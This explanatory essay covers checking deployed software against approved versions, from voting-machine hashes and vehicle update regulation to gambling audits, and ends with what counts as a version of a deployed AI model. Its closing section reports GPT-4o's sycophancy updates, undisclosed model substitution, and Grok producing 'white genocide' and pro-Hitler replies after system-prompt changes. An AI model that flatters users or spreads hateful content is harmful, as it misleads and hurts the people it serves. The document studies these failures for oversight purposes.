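Demand for reference hashes has grown since 2012. The EAC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 48 requests in the fiscal year, from nine states, 30 counties and two townships. More than 30 counties run checks, because a state can request the hashes once and pass them on. But the United States has more than 3,000 counties, and most states don't require the check.

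### What Texas requires in 2026

Texas has stricter rules than most states. A 2021 law made counties check a sample of their equipment before every election, and *Election Advisory No. 2022-30* (Ingram, 2022) set the minimum at one device of each type. A 2025 law, the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to testing of voting tabulation equipment*, has required counties since September 2025 to check every ballot-marking device, scanner and tabulation computer as soon as the vendor delivers it. Before each election, counties must also check ten devices or 5 percent of each type, whichever is fewer.

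The pre-election check is part of a public test, which the county must normally hold at least 48 days before election day. The law, as published by FindLaw, requires a testing board of at least two people, including, if possible, someone from each party that holds a primary. The reference hashes go from the laboratory to the Election Assistance Commission, then to the state, then to the county, so the vendor doesn't handle them.

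Ingram told counties in the advisory not to use a comparison tool from the vendor, but the Texas Secretary of State's 2026 training course still instructs counties with ES&S devices to compare the hashes with the company's scripts. The course also shows how to compare two hashes in an Excel spreadsheet, which would avoid relying on the vendor's tool. One slide gives the length of a SHA-256 hash as 32 characters, though the example beside it has 64.

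### The federal reviews in Delaware and Cochise counties

The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) also sends staff to watch counties check their machines, but it needs an invitation or permission from the state or county. EAC's *Delaware County Bureau of Elections, PA* (2025) describes a review on 13 March 2025 in a Pennsylvania county that has 428 precincts and uses Hart's Verity 2.7 system.

The county had previously checked 2 percent of precincts and agreed to raise this to 5 percent. Staff selected the precincts in public by rolling a ten-sided die. On 12 March, the day before the check, they took the chosen machines out of their locked cages and set them up. Members of the public watched the check. County staff ran it with remote advice from Hart employees, and the federal staff did not touch the equipment.

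The county got its reference hashes from the commission and used the open-source program WinMerge, on a laptop that was not part of the voting system, to compare them with the machines' hashes. Staff checked 22 precinct scanners, 23 ballot-marking devices and all the workstations, and every hash matched.

Cochise County, Arizona, asked for its review, which took place on 29 and 30 September 2025. The EAC's *Agreement to Participate in U.S. Election Assistance Commission Field Services Program* (2025) required the county to supply the equipment, the technical staff and, if needed, access to the vendor. ES&S trained the county's staff in the procedure beforehand and had someone on site, who did not handle the machines. Staff checked the main workstation, all four central scanners, all 23 polling-place scanners and seven ballot-marking devices chosen at random. All of them matched, according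 to the EAC's *Cochise County Elections Department, AZ Hash Verification Project Report* (2026), published eight months later.

The EAC published two other reviews in 2026. *Benton County, Washington Hash Verification Project* covers a July 2025 visit, and *Scott County Fielded System Review* reports that the devices checked in that Iowa county matched the reference hashes.

The results from Delaware County and Cochise County are good evidence that the counties had the right versions installed, especially in Cochise, where staff checked every scanner. They are much weaker evidence that nobody had tampered with a machine, because both checks relied on the voting machines to hash or export their own software. An insider in Delaware County would also have had a night to restore the original software on the selected machines.

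The results are also weak evidence about other counties. A county is less likely to invite federal staff if it suspects its machines will fail, and Delaware County was one of the few in Pennsylvania that did hash checks.

The commission praised Delaware for setting the machines up early, which saved time. It also suggested consulting past records to avoid selecting the same machines repeatedly. That would cover more machines over several elections, but it would let an insider predict which ones were unlikely to be checked next. A county can cover more machines without this risk by drawing a larger random sample.

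### How many machines to check

Suppose a county has 100 machines and someone has altered five. Texas law requires it to check five. The first machine drawn is unaltered with a probability of 95/100, the second with a probability of 94/99, and so on. The chance of missing all the altered machines is

95/100 × 94/99 × 93/98 × 92/97 × 91/96 ≈ 0.77

So the county would find nothing 77 percent of the time. In general, if *k* of *N* machines are altered and the county checks *n*, then

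P(miss) = C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the five, the county would have to check 45 machines. Here are the figures for counties of different sizes, with 5 percent of the machines altered each time:

| Machines | Altered | Sample in Texas | Chance of missing them all | Sample needed for 95% detection |
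|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 2 | 90% | 31 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 77% | 45 |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 59% | 51 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 60% | 57 |

In the last column, a county with 1,000 machines needs to check only 12 more than a county with 100. A percentage rule therefore requires too few checks in small counties, and the cap of ten keeps the required number too low to be useful in large ones. Counties may check more machines than the law requires.

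These figures assume that the check always recognises an altered machine and that nobody can predict which machines will be sampled. Under the same assumptions, and with one scanner for each precinct, Delaware's check of 22 of its 428 scanners had a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one only if at least about 54 were altered.

Five altered machines could change the result of a close election. If each of the 100 machines counts 500 votes, and the five switch one vote in ten from one candidate to the other, 250 votes move and the margin changes by 500, or one percentage point.

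There are two arguments for the Texas rule. The county has already checked every machine on delivery, so the sample only has to catch later changes. And a 23 percent chance of being caught may be enough to deter a county employee who would go to prison. Repeated checks also help if the altered machines stay altered, but the chance of catching them would only reach 95 percent after 12 elections.

### Brazil's election-day tests

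Brazil checks some machines on the morning of the vote, which leaves almost no time to change them afterwards. Its Superior Electoral Court writes the voting software itself. Before each election, the court and outside bodies such as political parties can digitally sign the final version in a public ceremony, and the court publishes the hashes.

Officials choose the polling places for the authenticity test only the day before, and visit them before voting starts. The machine checks the signatures on its software and prints the hashes, which observers can compare with the published ones. Because the machine checks its own software, the test depends partly on the security hardware that checks the software at start-up.

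Brazil also tests how its machines behave, in what it calls an integrity test. The day before the election, officials remove selected machines from polling places and replace them. On election day, they enter votes from prepared paper ballots into the removed machines, on camera, and compare the totals. In 2022 they tested 641 of nearly half a million machines this way. A random sample of that size would almost certainly have included a vote-switching machine if one in 100 had been switching votes, but would have had only a 47 percent chance of including one if the rate had been one in 1,000.

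A dishonest program might detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's emissions software did. It could do so, for example, if officials enter votes at a steadier pace than real voters. Partly to address this, the court added a pilot in 2022 in which real voters unlocked some of the test machines with their fingerprints.

### India's dispute over burnt memory

On 26 April 2024 India's Supreme Court refused a request from the Association for Democratic Reforms, which campaigns for cleaner elections, to have officials count all the paper slips that Indian voting machines print. But the court created a new check. Within seven days of a result, a candidate who came second or third could ask for the manufacturers' engineers to examine the "burnt memory", the chip that permanently stores the program, in 5 percent of the machines in each assembly segment. The candidate would pay for the examination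 and get the money back if tampering was found.

The Election Commission of India's procedure, published that July, centred on a mock poll instead. The candidate could have up to 1,400 votes cast on each chosen machine, and officials would compare the electronic total with the paper slips. The association went back to court, arguing that this was not what the judges had ordered.

The association had the better interpretation of the ruling. A program that changed votes only on election day would pass a mock poll held afterwards. Engineers could detect such a program by reading the memory if they had a reliable reference to compare its contents with.

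In February 2025 the judges said they had meant an engineer to verify the memory, and told the commission not to erase or reload the machines' data in the meantime. In May the commission agreed that engineers from the two state-owned manufacturers would check the memory and certify that nobody had tampered with it, with a mock poll if the candidate wanted one. Candidates therefore have to take the manufacturer's word for the result, much as Texas counties did when ES&S technicians confirmed their own installations.

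### Checking the outcome from paper

In 2006 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack of NIST proposed a way to depend less on these checks. They called a voting system software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the election outcome. A scanner that counts paper ballots can meet this definition, because people can count the same ballots by hand. Brazil's machines don't meet it, because they keep no paper record of each vote.

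A risk-limiting audit checks the reported winner against the paper ballots, usually without counting them all. Officials examine a random sample of ballots and keep adding to it until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, or until they have counted every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner. With a limit of 5 percent, an audit of a wrong result would lead to a full count at least 95 percent of the time.

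Texas began its first mandatory statewide risk-limiting audit on 18 November 2026. The contests included the US Senate race, in which James Talarico beat Ken Paxton by about 1.19 million votes, or 12 percentage points, as reported by Radcliffe (2026), in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*. The Texas Secretary of State's *Planning for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2026) sets out the steps:

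1. Each county lists its ballot containers and the number of ballots in each.
2. The state combines the lists and uses a random number generator to choose ballots. To start the generator, officials in November rolled 20 ten-sided dice in public.
3. The counties find the chosen ballots and read them by hand.
4. The state calculates the remaining risk with open-source software. If it is above the limit, the state draws more ballots.

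Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published a common method for the fourth step in 2012. Leaving other candidates aside, a 12-point lead means Talarico had 56 percent of the votes and Paxton 44. The auditors start with the number 1 and multiply it by 0.56/0.5 = 1.12 for every Talarico ballot they draw and by 0.44/0.5 = 0.88 for every Paxton ballot. With a risk limit of 5 percent, they can stop when the number reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

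If the race had really been a tie, the two multipliers would be equally likely and would average exactly 1, so the number would have no tendency to grow. Its chance of ever reaching 20 would be at most one in 20. If Paxton had really won, the chance would be smaller still. If the reported result is right, the auditors will need about 420 ballots on average, out of nearly ten million. For a one-point lead, they would need about 60,000.

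A few hundred random ballots are very unlikely to favour the wrong candidate by 12 points, so with such a wide margin, Lara Logan, a former CBS correspondent, was mistaken to call the Texas audit "worse than useless" because it looks at only a fraction of the votes. The activist Joe Oltmann, who has promoted disputed claims about the 2020 election, demanded a full hand count and the chain-of-custody records, which document who handled the ballots. He is right that these records matter, because if someone has replaced or removed ballots, the auditors will be sampling the wrong ones. The state's own instructions require chain of custody.

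The paper must also show what the voter chose. Most Texas counties use ballot-marking devices for all voters, according to *Texas Audit Laws*, a summary by the non-profit group Verified Voting. An altered device could print the wrong name, and the auditors would count it. Voters can read the printout, but many don't. In a mock election that Matthew Bernhard and colleagues at the University of Michigan described in 2020, the devices changed one vote on every printout. Only 6.6 percent of participants who weren't prompted to check their printouts reported the error to a poll worker. A hash check is therefore more important for these devices than for a scanner that reads hand-marked ballots.

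A few Texas counties also offer curbside voting on machines that keep no paper record, so auditors can't check those votes. The law doesn't explicitly require the risk-limiting audit to finish before the results become final.

Local races get less protection because the risk-limiting audit covers only statewide contests. Texas separately requires counties to hand-count the ballots from at least 1 percent of their polling places or from three polling places, whichever is greater. But in a general election for state and county offices, the Secretary of State picks no more than three contests and three other ballot items for that count. A county commissioner race decided by 40 votes may therefore get no hand count unless someone obtains a recount, and the hash check seven weeks earlier may have covered only a few of the machines that counted its ballots.

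## Updates that arrive after approval

A county may use the same program in its voting machines for years, but a carmaker can send new software every month to every car it has sold. Suppose a regulator approves a car's braking software in January, the carmaker updates it monthly, and an inspector checks cars in December against the hash of the approved version. The check fails every car whose owner accepted the updates and passes only those that missed all of them, including any fixes for known faults.

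The regulator can add the hash of each new version to its list, as the Election Assistance Commission does after an engineering change order. But someone still has to decide whether the new version belongs on the list, and a laboratory that takes months over each version can't keep up with monthly releases. Regulators have tried four ways of making this decision:

| Approach | Example | Who decides that an update may go out | What an inspector has to trust |
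|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the update process | UN Regulation 156 for vehicles | The carmaker, unless the update affects an approval | The carmaker's judgement about which updates affect an approval |
| Approve each significant update | China's rules for cars | The government, for significant updates | The carmaker's description of the update and the government's review |
| Approve a range of changes in advance | US rules for medical devices | The manufacturer, within an approved plan | The tests in the plan and the manufacturer's honesty in running them |
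| Audit afterwards | Britain's rules for online gambling | The gambling company, for minor updates | The company's own records until the audit |

### Regulation 156

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a carmaker needs type approval, which is permission to sell a product line after an authority has approved a representative example. Separate UN regulations cover steering, brakes, lights and so on, and a car needs approval under each. UN Regulation 156, which came into force on 22 January 2021, adds an approval for how the carmaker handles software updates (UN, 2021).

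The European Union has required this approval for all new types of car, van, lorry and bus since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from VCA, Britain's vehicle approval authority. Britain made it compulsory for most new types on 1 June 2026, as VCA's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025) had announced.

The carmaker first sets up a software update management system, a set of procedures for preparing, checking, recording and delivering updates. An authority then audits it. VCA says this differs from conventional vehicle regulations because its staff assess the carmaker's procedures and interview the people involved. In the Netherlands, the vehicle authority or a technical service it designates does the audit, according to RDW's *Software updates*. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years. The authority can check the system again at any time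 and withdraw the certificate, but if the certificate merely expires, existing car types keep their approvals.

These are the clauses that matter most to an inspector:

| Clause | What the carmaker must do |
|---|---|
| 7.1.1.2 | Identify every version of the software in an approved system, with a hash or checksum for each |
| 7.1.1.4 | Be able to check that the software on a component agrees with its identifier |
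| 7.1.1.5 | Find any other systems that depend on the one it is updating |
| 7.1.1.7 | Confirm that the update suits the last known hardware and software of each car |
| 7.1.1.8 to 7.1.1.10 | Assess whether the update affects an approved system, changes the car's functions or affects safety |
| 7.1.2.3 | Keep a register of the relevant software before and after each update, with hashes or checksums |
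| 7.1.2.5 | Record the update's purpose and effects, and whether the carmaker asked for approval |
| 7.2.1.1 | Protect updates against tampering |
| 7.2.2.1.1 | Make sure that a car can return to its old software, or to a safe state, if an update over the air fails |

The regulation counts a change of configuration parameters as a software update, so these duties apply even if a carmaker changes only a setting and leaves the program alone. A casino can make a similar change to a slot machine's payback percentage without changing the hash of its software.

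Under clauses 7.1.1.8 and 7.1.1.9, the carmaker has to assess whether an update affects type approval. It checks whether the update changes any parameter the authority used to approve a system, and whether it adds or enables a function the car didn't have at approval. It also checks whether the documents it gave the authority are still accurate and whether the old test results still cover the car. If the update affects an approval, the carmaker applies for an extension or a new approval. Otherwise it records its reasons and releases the update.

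Under UN Regulation 156, the carmaker itself decides whether an update affects a car's type approval, and it saves time and money if it decides that the update does not. The approval authority can demand the carmaker's records, but it might not see them until the update has reached hundreds of thousands of cars. American voting machine vendors have less freedom, because a laboratory has to endorse even a new model of USB drive.

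### Updates that do and don't need an extended approval

Kai Frederik Zastrow, a regulation specialist at the carmaker Stellantis, worked through an example of a steering update in a 2021 presentation, *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System*. The carmaker labels its approved steering software with an RXSWIN (RX Software Identification Number), where X is the number of the regulation. Steering comes under UN Regulation 79, so the software in the example starts out as R79SWIN 0023.

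1. The carmaker writes new steering software that affects compliance with Regulation 79.
2. The authority extends the steering approval, so the certificate changes from "Ext 00" to "Ext 01" and the identifier from R79SWIN 0023 to R79SWIN 0024.
3. The carmaker notifies the approval authorities that cars already on the road may receive 0024.
4. The owner accepts the update, and the car installs it by a secure process.
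5. At the car's next roadworthiness inspection, the inspector can check whether its software is authorised.

Suppose that a month later the carmaker corrects a spelling mistake in the steering computer's fault log. The software's hash changes, but the car steers as before and the old test results still apply. The carmaker adds the new version and its hash to the register, keeps the identifier at 0024 and releases the update without asking for approval. An inspector who had only the hash from step 2 would fail every car with the correction.

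Other updates are harder to classify, because software for one function can affect another. Matha (2026), in *Managing Software Updates for Smart Lights*, gives the example of a camera that recognises other traffic. New camera software could change when the headlights automatically switch to high beam, which UN Regulation 48 covers, and the lighting engineers might not know that the camera team had changed it. In Matha's account, the carmaker works through the questions in clause 7.1.2.5 and then asks its test house for Regulation 48 whether the certificate must change. This process works only if someone has already noticed that the camera software affects the headlights.

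### What an inspector learns from an RXSWIN

An inspector can read an RXSWIN through the standard diagnostic socket that mechanics use. The carmaker chooses the number, so unlike a hash, it does not change automatically when the software does. Reading R79SWIN 0024 shows which approved configuration the car's steering software is supposed to belong to, but does not prove that the software is one of the versions the carmaker registered under that number.

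An inspector with the register could go further by hashing the steering software and looking up the result. The two checks would give these results:

| What has happened | Reading the RXSWIN | Comparing the software's hash with the register |
|---|---|---|
| The car missed the approved steering update | Detects it | Detects it |
| The carmaker released a harmless correction | Passes, correctly | Passes, if the register is up to date |
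| The carmaker wrongly treated a major change as minor | Misses it | Misses it |
| A garage altered the software and left the number alone | Misses it | Detects it, if the hash comes from a reliable reading |

The third row describes the most serious weakness, because both the number and the register depend on the carmaker's own classification. To find a mistake in that classification, someone has to examine what the update does or test the car again.

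Regulation 156 offers some protection against the garage in the table. The carmaker must protect the RXSWIN against unauthorised modification and explain the protection confidentially to the authority. But the garage has no reason to modify the number, because it wants the car to keep reporting 0024 while running different software. The carmaker must also have a way to check that a component's software matches its RXSWIN, but the regulation doesn't require the carmaker to make that check available to roadside or roadworthiness inspectors.

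The original regulation also let a carmaker leave RXSWINs out of the car if it declared the software versions to the authority, linked them to the approvals and updated the declaration after every change. Inspectors would then read the version numbers from the diagnostic socket. Unlike an RXSWIN, a version number can distinguish the corrected fault log from the old one, but altered software could report a false version number just as easily as a false RXSWIN.

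### The 2026 amendments and the questions about them

In November 2025 the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the 01 series of amendments, which revises the RXSWIN rules. Forty-two parties voted in favour and none against, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the forum's documents. Since 4 June 2026 the amendments have bound every country that applies the regulation, according to the UN's *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU N° 156* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2024) summarises an early draft that would have made RXSWINs compulsory and let countries stop registering new vehicles without them by 2028.

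In 2026, officials were still working out what the new rules require. Under one interpretation, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a carmaker that updates cars on the road needs an RXSWIN for every approval it assesses during the update, except for systems whose software it doesn't plan to update. In the camera example, the carmaker would need one for the headlights even if it decided the headlight approval was unaffected. The same document proposes dropping the duty to declare every change of software version, because carmakers would already declare versions under each separate regulation.

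This reasoning depends on text that many of the separate regulations don't yet contain. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a proposal to add it to 13 regulations, including those on steering and braking. The proposal would also let a carmaker hold separate approvals for software on cars already registered and software on new cars. The software can differ when the factory changes a component or the UN tightens a rule, because an older car may be unable to run the newer version. The responsible working party was still circulating changes to the proposal in September.

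OICA, the international association of carmakers, doubts that adding RXSWIN text to each regulation is worthwhile. In February its representative questioned what the text would add and warned of circular references to Regulation 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) records OICA's September estimate that more than 100 regulations would need amending. The burden is real, but leaving the text out would create a gap. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*, Japan asked whether a carmaker may make updates that affect an approval if the regulation behind that approval has no RXSWIN text.

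Japan also asked whether authorities other than the one that approved a car can see the carmaker's register. Countries that apply a UN regulation accept each other's approvals under it, so a car with a Dutch approval may be driven only in Japan. If only the Dutch authority can see the register, a Japanese inspector can read the number but can't look up the matching versions and hashes.

Germany raised a similar problem after one authority certified a carmaker's management system and a different one approved the vehicle. It proposed that the same authority do both. Britain replied in April that this would have huge consequences for carmakers that use several authorities, and suggested that the authorities exchange information instead. Germany had the stronger argument about responsibility, because when the roles are split, the authority approving the vehicle relies on an audit it didn't carry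 out. In May, the two countries submitted a joint proposal with France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands.

### China's rules for over-the-air updates

China gives its government a larger part in individual updates. Since 2022 carmakers have had to file each over-the-air update with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology before sending it out. What happens next depends on what the update changes:

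- If the update doesn't affect safety, emissions, energy use or theft protection, the carmaker can release it after filing.
- If it does affect one of these, the carmaker must also submit evidence that the car still meets the standards.
- If it changes a technical parameter in the car's approval, the carmaker must have the approval changed first.
- If it concerns automated driving at level 3 or above, where the car drives itself under certain conditions, the ministry must approve the update.

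On 28 February 2025, the ministry and the market regulator tightened these rules in a joint notice on connected cars. The notice repeats that a carmaker may not send out an update it hasn't filed and forbids using updates to conceal defects. An update that repairs a safety defect counts as a recall, so the carmaker has to report it to the market regulator as well.

A month later, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on a motorway in Anhui province shortly after its driver-assistance system was in control, and three people died. On 16 April the ministry summoned about 60 industry representatives. It told them not to use customers' cars to test driver-assistance features through remote updates without approval, and to update less often. Driver assistance, in which the human remains responsible, is below level 3, so for many of these updates manufacturers had previously needed only to file and provide evidence.

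An inspector in China can rely on more outside review than one in Europe, at least for significant updates. But the carmaker still writes the filing. If the carmaker describes a change to the brakes as a change to the entertainment screen, officials may put the update in the wrong category, and the installed software would still match the filed version. Review also delays repairs, which is dangerous when an update fixes a fault in the brakes. China has since added requirements much like those in Regulation 156. Its national standard GB 44496 has required an update management system for new types of car since 1 January 2026.

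### Self-certification and Tesla's Boombox

The United States has no type approval for vehicle safety. Carmakers themselves certify that each car meets the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can buy cars, test them and order a recall. Carmakers don't need the agency's permission to update a car's software, though the law forbids them from knowingly disabling equipment that a standard requires.

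In December 2020 Tesla sent its cars an update with Boombox, a feature that let owners play music, animal noises and their own recordings through an outside speaker, even while driving. The same speaker plays the pedestrian warning sound that a federal standard requires because electric cars are so quiet at low speed. In February 2022 Tesla recalled 578,607 cars because Boombox could drown out the warning. Another update disabled Boombox whenever the car was in drive, neutral or reverse. In April Tesla recalled almost the same cars again because Boombox still worked during Summon, which moves the car with nobody in the driver's seat.

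A hash check would not have found this fault, because every car was running software that Tesla had written, signed and sent. UN Regulation 156 would have required Tesla to assess whether a new function affected the car's approval under UN Regulation 138, which covers the warning sounds of quiet vehicles. This assessment might have prevented the fault, but Tesla's engineers would have made it, and they overlooked Summon even when they were repairing the same problem.

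The American system lets a carmaker send out a repair on the day it is ready, but it also let Boombox stay on the road for 14 months. An inspector under this system has to trust the carmaker's certification until the agency, a customer or the carmaker finds a violation.

### Change plans for medical devices

A medical device manufacturer in the United States may have to send a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration if it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve some changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its device, and the agency reviews the two together. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

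The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024, divides a manufacturer's plan for changes into three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and it specifies the results a new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact.

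Suppose the agency approves a hospital monitor that recognises 90 percent of emergencies and gives ten false alarms a day. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided that it still recognises at least 90 percent of the emergencies in a test set. The manufacturer then develops three new versions:

| New version | Emergencies recognised | False alarms a day | Result |
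|---|---|---|---|
| A, for adults | 92% | 6 | May go out under the plan |
| B, for adults | 88% | 2 | May not go out, because it fails the test |
| C, for adults and children | 93% | 6 | Needs a new submission, because the plan doesn't cover children |

When an agency approves a plan for future updates, an inspector can't list the hashes of those updates because the software doesn't exist yet. The manufacturer has to record each hash later, together with the test results that justified the release. The inspector can then confirm that a device has the recorded version, but has to trust the test results or repeat the tests.

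A bad version can also pass the test by luck. If the test set contains 400 emergencies, a version that recognises only 88 percent of emergencies will score at least 90 percent about 12 percent of the time. A manufacturer that tried ten such versions on independent test sets would have a better than 70 percent chance that at least one passed. Reusing one test set makes the exact figure harder to calculate, and the developers may gradually fit the software to those 400 cases. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data. The FDA asks manufacturers in its guidance to keep test data separate from training data.

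Many small changes could also add up to a device the agency would not have approved. A competitor claiming that its device is equivalent to one with a plan must, by law, compare it with the version the agency reviewed, before any changes under the plan. This keeps later versions from becoming the standard for other companies' devices, but it doesn't stop the original device from drifting. The fixed minimum in the plan prevents that drift if it covers everything that matters to patients.

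### Yearly audits of online gambling games

A slot game on a website runs partly on the gambling company's servers, so an inspector can't open a cabinet and remove the storage. The company can also replace the game for every player at once. Britain's Gambling Commission requires an approved test house to examine a new game before its release. The test house must also examine major updates, such as a new random number generator or a change to the odds, but companies can test minor updates themselves.

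Once a year a test house audits how the company has handled its games and updates. The auditors can look for major changes that the company classified as minor, a mistake that neither an RXSWIN nor a carmaker's register would reveal. But an update released the day after an audit could be in use for almost a year before the next one.

The commission therefore also makes companies monitor how much each game pays back. The company compares the actual payback percentage with the one the game should have. With σ as the standard deviation of the payout on a £1 bet, the average payout over *n* bets has a standard deviation of

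σ / √*n*

Suppose the payout on a £1 bet has a standard deviation of £10, and the company investigates any game whose measured payback falls more than two standard errors below the correct percentage. If a faulty update lowers the payback from 95 to 90 percent, the company has about an 84 percent chance of detecting the drop after 360,000 bets. If the payback falls only to 94 percent, it needs nine million bets for the same chance. An obscure game might never receive that many, though a popular one might within days.

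With this threshold, about 2 percent of correct games would trigger an alarm at each check. A company with 1,000 games would have about 23 false alarms per check. A stricter threshold would reduce them, but it would then take more bets to detect a real fault.

Unlike hashing, monitoring can find a fault that was already in the game when the test house approved it, but it misses faults that don't change the average payout. In October 2020 Corrine Durber, a Paddy Power customer, was playing Wild Hatter when the screen showed she had won the "Monster Jackpot" of about £1.1 million. The company paid her about £20,000, saying that its random number generator had selected the smaller "Daily Jackpot" and that an error had made the screen show the wrong one. The High Court ruled in March 2025 that Paddy Power had to pay the full amount. Because the company had originally paid what the generator selected,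 its payback figures would have looked normal.

The company also collects the payout data itself, so a regulator or test house would have to compare the figures with an independent record, such as players' account balances, before relying on them.

### California's Smog Check

California reads a checksum of the engine software from individual cars, and it has found a workable way to allow for updates. Most cars there need an emissions inspection, called a Smog Check, every two years once they are a few years old. For petrol cars from model year 2000 onwards and diesels from 1998 onwards, the inspector connects a device to the diagnostic socket. On cars that support it, the device reads the software's calibration ID, which is a label much like a version number, and its calibration verification number (CVN), the checksum that the car's computer calculates from the software.

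The device sends the software's ID and calibration verification number (CVN) to California's Bureau of Automotive Repair, which compares them with its records. Carmakers have to give the state the ID and CVN for each version of their software, including updates, so a car can pass with an old factory version as well as with the latest one. A car with modified software can also pass if the state's air regulator has tested and approved that software. Since 19 July 2021, a car with any other software has failed, and the owner has to restore approved software before it can pass.

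Tampering after approval is common enough to justify checking for it. In 2020 the EPA estimated that people had removed or disabled the emission controls on more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks in the United States over about ten years, roughly 15 percent of the diesel pickups that originally had them. Removing the hardware normally means changing the software too, because the original software will detect the missing parts and may reduce the engine's power.

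The check's main weakness is that the engine software reports its own CVN, so altered software can fake the result, as it can on a voting machine. The check therefore works best against drivers who bought an ordinary performance "tune" without thinking about the inspection, or whose supplier didn't disguise the change.

The CVN is also short, normally 32 bits, so someone who knew how the computer calculated it could force a match by changing unused bytes, as with a slot machine's CRC-16. There are about 4.3 billion possible values, so trial and error at a million attempts a second would take a little over an hour on average. If the computer uses a simple checksum such as a CRC, they could calculate the right bytes directly.

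A dishonest inspector can avoid the software check by connecting the device to a different car, a fraud known as clean plugging. The bureau looks for it in the data stations send, for instance by comparing the vehicle identification number from the car's computer with the one on the paperwork. Older cars may not report that number, and a device that imitates a car can report a false one.

This check shows only whether a car's software is on the state's list, not whether the car pollutes more than it should. Volkswagen's diesels, which did pollute more than they should have, would have passed with their factory software.

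## What counts as the version of a deployed AI model

California can check a car's engine software because carmakers give the state a list of approved versions. To check an AI chatbot the same way, an inspector would first have to decide what counts as a version. The model's name is little help, because it can stay the same when the model changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, had five major updates in its first year, all under that name.

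### The components of a version

The largest component is the weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. To answer a question, a computer combines the weights with the text so far and scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights are stored in ordinary files, so anyone with the files can hash them.

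The rest of the system, the serving stack, also affects the answers. For an audited model and a deployed one to be the same, a regulator would have to fix all of these:

| Component | Can an inspector hash it? | When it changes | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | After further training, often every few months | Can be large |
| Numerical format of the weights | Yes, because each format is a different file | When the provider wants cheaper or faster answers | Usually small |
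| Inference code and hardware, which do the calculation | The code, but not the chips | With software releases and new servers | Tiny, unless there is a fault |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Yes, but users can often choose their own | When the provider changes a default, or with each request | Can be large |
| System prompt, the provider's standing instructions | Yes, apart from details such as today's date | At any time, within minutes | Can be large |
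| Filters that block requests or answers | Yes | When people find ways around them | Decide which answers reach the user |
| Tools, such as web search | The tool's code, but not the pages it finds | The code occasionally, the pages constantly | Can be large |
| Routing, which sends each request to a server or model | The rules, but not the choice made for one request | The rules with software releases, the choice with every request | As large as the difference between the models |

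Some services also keep notes about each user and add them to the conversation. Like the votes in a voting machine, these notes have no reference hash.

A provider can shrink a model by rounding its weights, which is called quantisation. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and half that at 8 bits. In one common 8-bit format, 0.1234 becomes 0.125. The smaller file has a different hash, though the model usually answers much as before. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, count undisclosed quantisation as a form of model substitution, which means serving a different or altered model under the claimed model's name. A provider might also substitute a smaller model to save money, or a variant with extra training when the requested model is overloaded.

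Identical weights can give slightly different scores on different chips, because chips round as they add and may add in different orders. If each sum is rounded to three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. When two tokens have almost the same score, such a difference can change which one the computer picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

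The computer also doesn't always pick the token with the highest score. It usually picks at random, giving token *i*, with score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the probability

p<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>z<sub>i</sub>/T</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>z<sub>j</sub>/T</sup>

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. If only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by 1, the better one has a 73 percent chance at a temperature of 1 and an 88 percent chance at 0.5. The same version can therefore give two answers to the same question, and an inspector can't identify a version by comparing single answers.

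### Grok's system prompt

xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt, and it began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa even when they had asked about something else. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. The company promised to publish its prompts so that the public could review every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

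Grok's prompt went wrong again on 7 July, when an update to other code brought back old instructions. One said that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The update was live for 16 hours, and Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's engineers then experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). In the same statement, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". If so, a hash of the model's weights would have matched throughout the incident.

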